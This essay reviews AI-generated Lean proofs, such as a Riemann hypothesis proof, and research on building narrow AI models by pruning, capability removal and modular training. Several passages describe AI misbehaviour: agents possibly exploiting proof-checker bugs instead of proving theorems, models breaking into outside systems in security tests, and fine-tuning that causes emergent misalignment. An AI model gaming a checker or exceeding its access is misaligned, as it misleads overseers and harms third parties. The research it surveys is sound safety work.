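On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to 17 million lines of Lean. No human has read it through, as McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, points out. The next day the volunteers who maintain Lean's library and tools declared that they had full confidence in it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons:

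- **The statement is right.** It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem with the one in Mathlib.
- **The proof is valid.** Lean's own kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

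Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules of the code passed, and that the proof relies on only three standard axioms. One independent checker, nanoda, took under 28 minutes. The result also means Joseph Shunia's 120-state machine will never halt.

The checkers can also contain mistakes. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel over many years, until powerful AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. Some mathematicians began to worry that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

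Using several checkers helps, because a false proof would have to exploit a bug in each of them. Breitner built con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem, assuming set theory is consistent. This provides about as much certainty as is practically possible, and more than the neural network verifiers offered for ACAS Xu, where rounding errors could invalidate a result.

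### Whether it is the right theorem

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A statement that is true but too easy to prove is more dangerous than a false one, which does little damage because nobody can prove it. Suppose someone had mistakenly added the assumption that a is odd to the theorem about even numbers. No number is both even and odd, and anything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel would accept a proof that a + b = 7.

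Long definitions make such mistakes hard to spot. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code contain the definitions needed to understand the theorem's statement. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most complicated definitions.

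A proof can also be sound but cover less than the paper it comes with. About 290 of OpenAI's October results came with Lean code, and in around 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard adds that OpenAI never said otherwise.

In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with a space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere but a different fine structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean checked this one counterexample. The accompanying papers also claim that infinitely many such spaces exist.

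People still have much less to check. To trust the Riemann proof, they had to examine one short statement and the definitions behind it, and could leave 17 million lines to the checkers.

### What the system does while it works

A valid proof does not show how the agents behaved while searching for it. The Navier–Stokes agents ran code and sent 2.7 million messages. If one of them had broken into another company's computers to get more processing power, Lean would still have accepted the proof. General models could do this, since Anthropic's broke into outside systems during security tests. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated the agents throughout, so it relied on the usual methods of confining a general system, which Lean's kernel did not replace.

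Even a finished proof file can be a risk, because Lean is a programming language and compiling a proof can run code. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of Lean on Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard opened them in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete everything on the machine. The people who checked the Riemann proof ran the checkers on an exported list of inferences, which can't run code.

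The kernel can't show where an idea came from either. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* describes the dispute over Navier–Stokes with Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had spent months on the problem. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see his unpublished work. It also says it can't rule out that anonymised data from his use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this is unlikely.

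### Finding proofs and checking them

General models may have succeeded in 2026 because they were general. They can draw on every branch of mathematics at once, and specialists saw them do it. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved part of a result about repeated quantum games and left the rest open. The AI proof starts where that paper stopped. Yuen recounts in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that it gets past the paper's limits with techniques probably known to specialists in other fields. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognises one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

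Another explanation gives the narrow tool more of the credit. When OpenAI presented attempts at ten research problems in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Four mathematicians could check one proof in May, but nobody could quickly referee the 722 papers OpenAI released in October. By mid-November, three of those papers had been withdrawn because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. Yuen needed time to digest the proof about quantum games, but presumed it was correct because it came with Lean code.

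Exact checking may also have helped produce the gains. AlphaProof learned from proofs that Lean accepted, and a company can train a general model the same way. OpenAI doesn't say in its account of the Navier–Stokes work whether it trained its model this way.

Both explanations are partly right, but only one is relevant to a ban on general systems. If governments had stopped their development in 2025, Lean would still exist, and specialised provers would have kept improving and might have reached some of these results later. But there is no evidence that the provers would have found most of the results by now, so in this field narrow tools have not delivered most of the benefits. Without Lean, general models would probably still have found many of the proofs, but mathematicians would be years behind in checking which were correct.

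So far, the loss would have been in knowledge. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knew of no direct practical uses for the October results, but he expects some once people understand the ideas. That may take a while, because a proof can establish that a theorem is true without explaining why. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

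Proof checkers make general models more useful to people who distrust them. A mathematician can now have a frontier model formalise a new paper without having to trust the model, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions for doing so. This is a better division of labour than Karnofsky's tool AI, whose users would have to judge the advice themselves. But someone still has to build and confine the general model, which Aguirre wants to avoid.

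It also works only where people can specify exactly what counts as success. When OpenAI announced the local smoothing proof, it also announced a result in theoretical physics. According to 杨's report, Lean had checked the results in mathematics and computer science, but the company left the physics result to expert reviewers, including a Nobel laureate. Nobody can write a formal statement that a drug is safe for patients, so medicine will continue to depend on trials.

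Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), draws a more worrying conclusion. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes developing better AI. A kernel protects people from false theorems, but not from a general system that becomes more capable by practising against reliable tests.

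## Making narrow models out of general ones: the MIT experiments

The general models that proved theorems in 2026 can also write software, discuss chemistry and break into computers. A model that was just as good at mathematics but could do nothing else would prove the same theorems with much less risk. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studies two ways of making narrow models: training a network only on the skill people want, and cutting a general network down to that skill. Part of the motivation came from Tegmark's proposal to build tools instead of AGI, and the paper suggests that narrow systems may be safer and easier to verify.

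### Learning a skill from narrow data alone

The experiments use a puzzle about parity, or whether a count is odd or even. A network receives a row of 0s and 1s and must output 1 if the number of 1s in certain positions is odd, and 0 if it is even. The network is not given the positions that count. Suppose the row is 0110100110 and the positions that count are the second, third, fourth and eighth. They contain 1, 1, 0 and 1, which makes three 1s, so the answer is 1.

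Parity is hard to learn from examples because a partial solution does no better than guessing. A learner that has found three of the four positions still gets only half the answers right, because the fourth bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the answer depends on which it is.

In the main experiment, each row had 64 of these bits, including four groups of four that affected the answer. Four extra bits acted as switches, one for each group. If only one switch was on, the network had to find the parity of that group's four bits. In the combined task, all four switches were on, and the network had to find the parity of all 16 bits.

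Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined one. Within two billion examples, 27 of the 40 learned the combined task, usually in the first 200 million. When the researchers trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, none learned it within two billion examples.

The simple tasks help because the parity of 16 bits is the parity of the four groups' answers. If the groups' answers are 1, 0, 1 and 1, three groups are odd, so the total is odd. A network that has learned the simple tasks only has to combine four values. Without those tasks, it has to find all 16 positions at once. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Training doesn't try these one by one, but the numbers give an idea of how much harder the combined task is to learn directly.

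This explanation fits another result. A network with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) can compute the groups' answers in one layer and combine them in the next. Networks with one hidden layer learned the combined task less often, in 19 of 40 runs, and much more slowly. But they still did better than the networks trained only on the combined task, so the mixture must also help in some other way.

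Michaud and colleagues warn that the task is "fairly contrived" and that they don't know how strong the effect is in real tasks. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on broad text data. AlphaFold similarly learned from protein data.

The additional data in the experiment was also fairly narrow, because each simple task was a component of the combined one. The result suggests that a specialist model may need training on the components of its skill, which is much less than training on everything. But its builders have to know what those components are. Nobody has a complete list of them for mathematics or programming, and training on a huge range of text is a way to cover them without one.

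Broad data also helps when specialised data is scarce. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by the data company DatologyAI, describes tests with chemistry, written music and mathematical proofs, using about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each subject. When the researchers gave a model general training and then trained it on one subject alone, its results on unseen examples began to get worse after about five passes through the specialised data, because it was memorising the examples. When they mixed the same data into the general training from the start, the model could go through it 33 times and still memorise less during the later specialised training.

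On proofs, a model with one billion parameters (learned numbers) that had specialised data mixed into its initial training beat a model three times its size that was trained on that data only at the end. In chemistry, early mixing closed only 23% of the gap between the two sizes, probably because ordinary web text already covers more chemistry than proofs. Even with early mixing, at least 95% of the initial training data was general, so this method makes a better specialist but still starts with a general model.

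### Cutting a general network down

If a skill is easier to learn alongside others, developers could train a general network first and then remove what they don't want. Michaud and colleagues compared several techniques for making a smaller, specialised network.

**Pruning** deletes neurons, the units that make up a network. The researchers score each neuron by how much the network's average error on the wanted task changes without it:

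score = |average error with the neuron − average error without it|

They delete the neurons with the lowest scores, then train the remaining network to recover lost performance.

**Distillation** trains a small network to copy a large one's probabilities. For an image of a smudged 8, the large network might give 80% to 8 and 15% to 6, which is more informative than the label "8" alone.

**A group-sparsity penalty** encourages a network to use fewer neurons, which makes it easier to prune. During further training, the network minimises

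error on the wanted task + λ × Σ √(sum of the squares of a neuron's weights)

The sum runs over all the neurons, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a network needs four weights of size 1. They add √4 = 2 to the sum if they all belong to one neuron, but 1 each, for a total of 4, if they belong to four different neurons. Training therefore tends to concentrate large weights in a few neurons and shrink the weights of the others towards zero.

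To see whether pruning could remove a skill, the researchers trained networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks, then tried to keep one family's combined task and remove the other's. This was hard because many neurons mattered to both families. The overlap arose because ordinary training does nothing to keep a network's skills apart.

The researchers pruned each network as far as they could while still being able to restore the wanted skill to 98% accuracy. In many networks, 1,000 steps of retraining also brought back part of the unwanted skill. That is too few steps to learn the combined task from scratch, so some of the machinery for it must have survived. How much survived varied with the random numbers each network started from, and in some networks pruning did remove the unwanted skill.

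The group-sparsity penalty worked better. After 10,000 steps of training on the wanted skill with the penalty, the researchers could prune more neurons, and retraining no longer restored the unwanted skill.

### Handwritten digits and Python

The researchers then tried more realistic tasks. They started with a network that recognised all ten handwritten digits with 98.7% accuracy, and made small networks from it that recognised only the even digits. Each small network had to reach 97% accuracy. They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general language model with about a billion parameters, to make models that specialised in predicting the text of Python programs. For comparison, they trained other models from scratch or distilled them from a larger Llama model.

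| Method | Even digits | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Worse than pruning | Much less efficient than pruning |
| Distillation | Worse than pruning | Much less efficient than pruning |
| Pruning, then retraining | Beat distillation and training from scratch | Best |
| Group-sparsity penalty with pruning | Also beat them, but was sensitive to its settings | Worked, but seemed less efficient than pruning and retraining |

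Pruning needed the least additional data to reach a given performance and size. This comparison leaves out the data used to train the general model, so it applies only if someone has already built one. A government that banned general models could not rely on pruning new ones to produce narrow models.

Deleting neurons at random also worked about as well as deleting those with the lowest scores, once the researchers retrained the Python models. They therefore found no separate set of "Python neurons" to keep. They used a simple pruning method, and a better one might find more structure.

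The experiments also didn't test what else the pruned digit networks and language models could do. They show that people can shrink a general model while keeping one skill, but they don't show whether it loses its other skills, which is the more important question for safety.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that whether a narrow model can match a general one depends on what makes general models capable. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, people should be able to copy out the ones they want. But if its abilities come from a single method of reasoning, a narrow model may never be as strong.

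### Removing a skill for good

Developers could instead keep a general model and remove only its dangerous skills. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested existing ways of doing this after training. As stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, they used harmless subjects such as geography and the programming language Perl, in models with up to eight billion parameters. No method could remove a skill without harming related ones and also withstand retraining. Some edits reduced a model's ability in Perl without much harm to its other programming, but retraining on eight examples restored at least half of the lost ability. Some models that refused to answer geography questions could still recognise the right answers.

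These results agree with a review of earlier work in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which concludes that removing a capability once a model has it is extremely hard. Developers can avoid the problem by filtering the training data so that the model never learns the capability. But filters miss some dangerous text and discard some useful text.

Another approach is to decide during training where the skill will go. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, set aside a small part of a network for biology and trained it on Wikipedia:

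- Articles clearly about biology changed only that part.
- For articles clearly about something else, the researchers switched that part off, so the rest of the network learned to work without it.
- Articles that were hard to classify could change the whole network.

After training, the researchers deleted the biology part. The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to regain its lost performance, compared with 13 million after a standard method of removing knowledge from a finished model. Models trained on filtered data needed 85 to 92 million, so deleting the part was about as durable as never teaching the model biology. The researchers' method slowed learning about other subjects by 6%.

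In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) developed a related method for models with up to five billion parameters. They added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. One training run produces every version, whereas filtering would require a separate run for each.

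The modules are especially useful when developers haven't labelled all their data. Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their data, then tested models on subjects that were supposed to be missing. With filtering, the models did as well on those subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training. With the modules switched off, the figure was 60%. Part of that 60% probably reflects a general grasp of language, which helps a model predict text on any subject.

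Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one. They also haven't tested whether the separation survives the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The method could make a general model less dangerous, but it doesn't make the model narrow, because a model without its virology module can still do almost everything else.

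### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Many companies make specialists by fine-tuning, which means training a general model further on examples of one job. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can change the model's behaviour far outside that job. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on requests for code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, nor did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational.

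Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with 6,000 coding examples in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They also produced it with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, but not with good advice on the same subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in models with only half a billion parameters. It also reports that experts surveyed before the original discovery was published had not expected it.

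One explanation is that a model learns about many kinds of character from its original training text, and harmful examples push it towards playing a bad one. The OpenAI team found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar patterns in four other models. Strengthening a single pattern made as many as 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned. They traced the patterns to web documents that included stories about villains.

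*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes this explanation. The researchers measured how similar each test question was to the fine-tuning data, using the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The less similar the question, the less harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Models simply told to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Presenting the same content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%.

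Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that they could predict the results from a model's activity before fine-tuning. The two explanations may be partly compatible, since similarity could determine how far a persona spreads. But Li and colleagues' results count against the idea that fine-tuning replaces the whole model with an evil character.

Researchers also disagree about how easily developers can repair the damage. The OpenAI team fully suppressed the misbehaviour caused by fine-tuning on insecure code with 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similarly quick recovery in different experiments, but traced much of it to differences in the length of the training answers. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misbehave and recover.

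The main lesson for narrow AI is the same under all of these explanations. A model fine-tuned to write code can still answer questions about money or politics, so a flaw in its coding training can affect those answers too.

Other ways of narrowing a model may carry the same risk. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) links it to removing knowledge from a model. Distillation can also pass on hidden faults. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers and removed any with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. People who distil a specialist from a general model therefore can't rely on checking the training examples for visibly harmful content.

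### Small specialists

Narrow models made from general ones can still be very good at their tasks. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) tested whether models could identify how two things in a sentence are related, for example that one caused the other. Small models trained for this scored 0.88 out of 1, while leading general models, given no training examples for the task, scored 0.70. The small models also cost far less to run.

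*Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) describes seven-billion-parameter models that received extra training on German medical text. In comparisons with a general model more than three times as large, one family of these models won about 3.5 times as often as it had before the extra training. But the process also made the models wordier and more likely to mix languages.

Developers can do the general training once and use it for several specialist models. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) studies a method that trains one model on every subject, copies it, then trains each copy on a different subject. The shared stage teaches grammar and other things that all the copies need. All these models do best in their own specialties, but their developers haven't shown that they can't do other things.

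### Specialising for performance

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue for specialised AI because they expect it to perform better. Their case does not depend on it being safer. They argue that even people are specialists, good mainly at what their ancestors needed to survive and poor at chess compared with computers.

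Goldfeder and colleagues base part of their case on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. The assumptions that help a method on some problems make it worse on others. They add that computing power is limited, so a system that uses all of it on one task should do better at that task than a system that divides it among many. Training on several tasks can also make a network worse at each of them if the tasks compete for the same neurons. They doubt that one system could both predict how proteins fold and fold laundry as well as two specialized systems could.

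The theorem supports this argument less than it seems to. It counts every possible problem equally, including problems with no pattern, whereas the problems people care about have a lot in common. A learner needs assumptions that suit those problems, but the same assumptions can suit more than one of them. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, as the parity tasks did.

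The argument about limited resources is stronger when two developers have the same budget. In practice, a company can spend far more on a general model because it can sell the model to many kinds of customer. The argument fits protein shape prediction, where specialised programs lead, but not mathematics, where general models lead.

Narrow training has worked best where people have plenty of data about the task and a clear way to score the results. Weather records and experimental protein structures provide both, and a Go program can generate its own games. The inputs and outputs of these tasks also look nothing like ordinary text, so a language model's broad training on text gives it less of an advantage.

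Goldfeder and colleagues hope to build a system that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and at other useful tasks too. They would measure its progress by how quickly it learns, and they expect it to combine many specialised parts, much like Drexler's services. But Aguirre considers the ability to learn new tasks part of generality, so this system would count as general under his rules.
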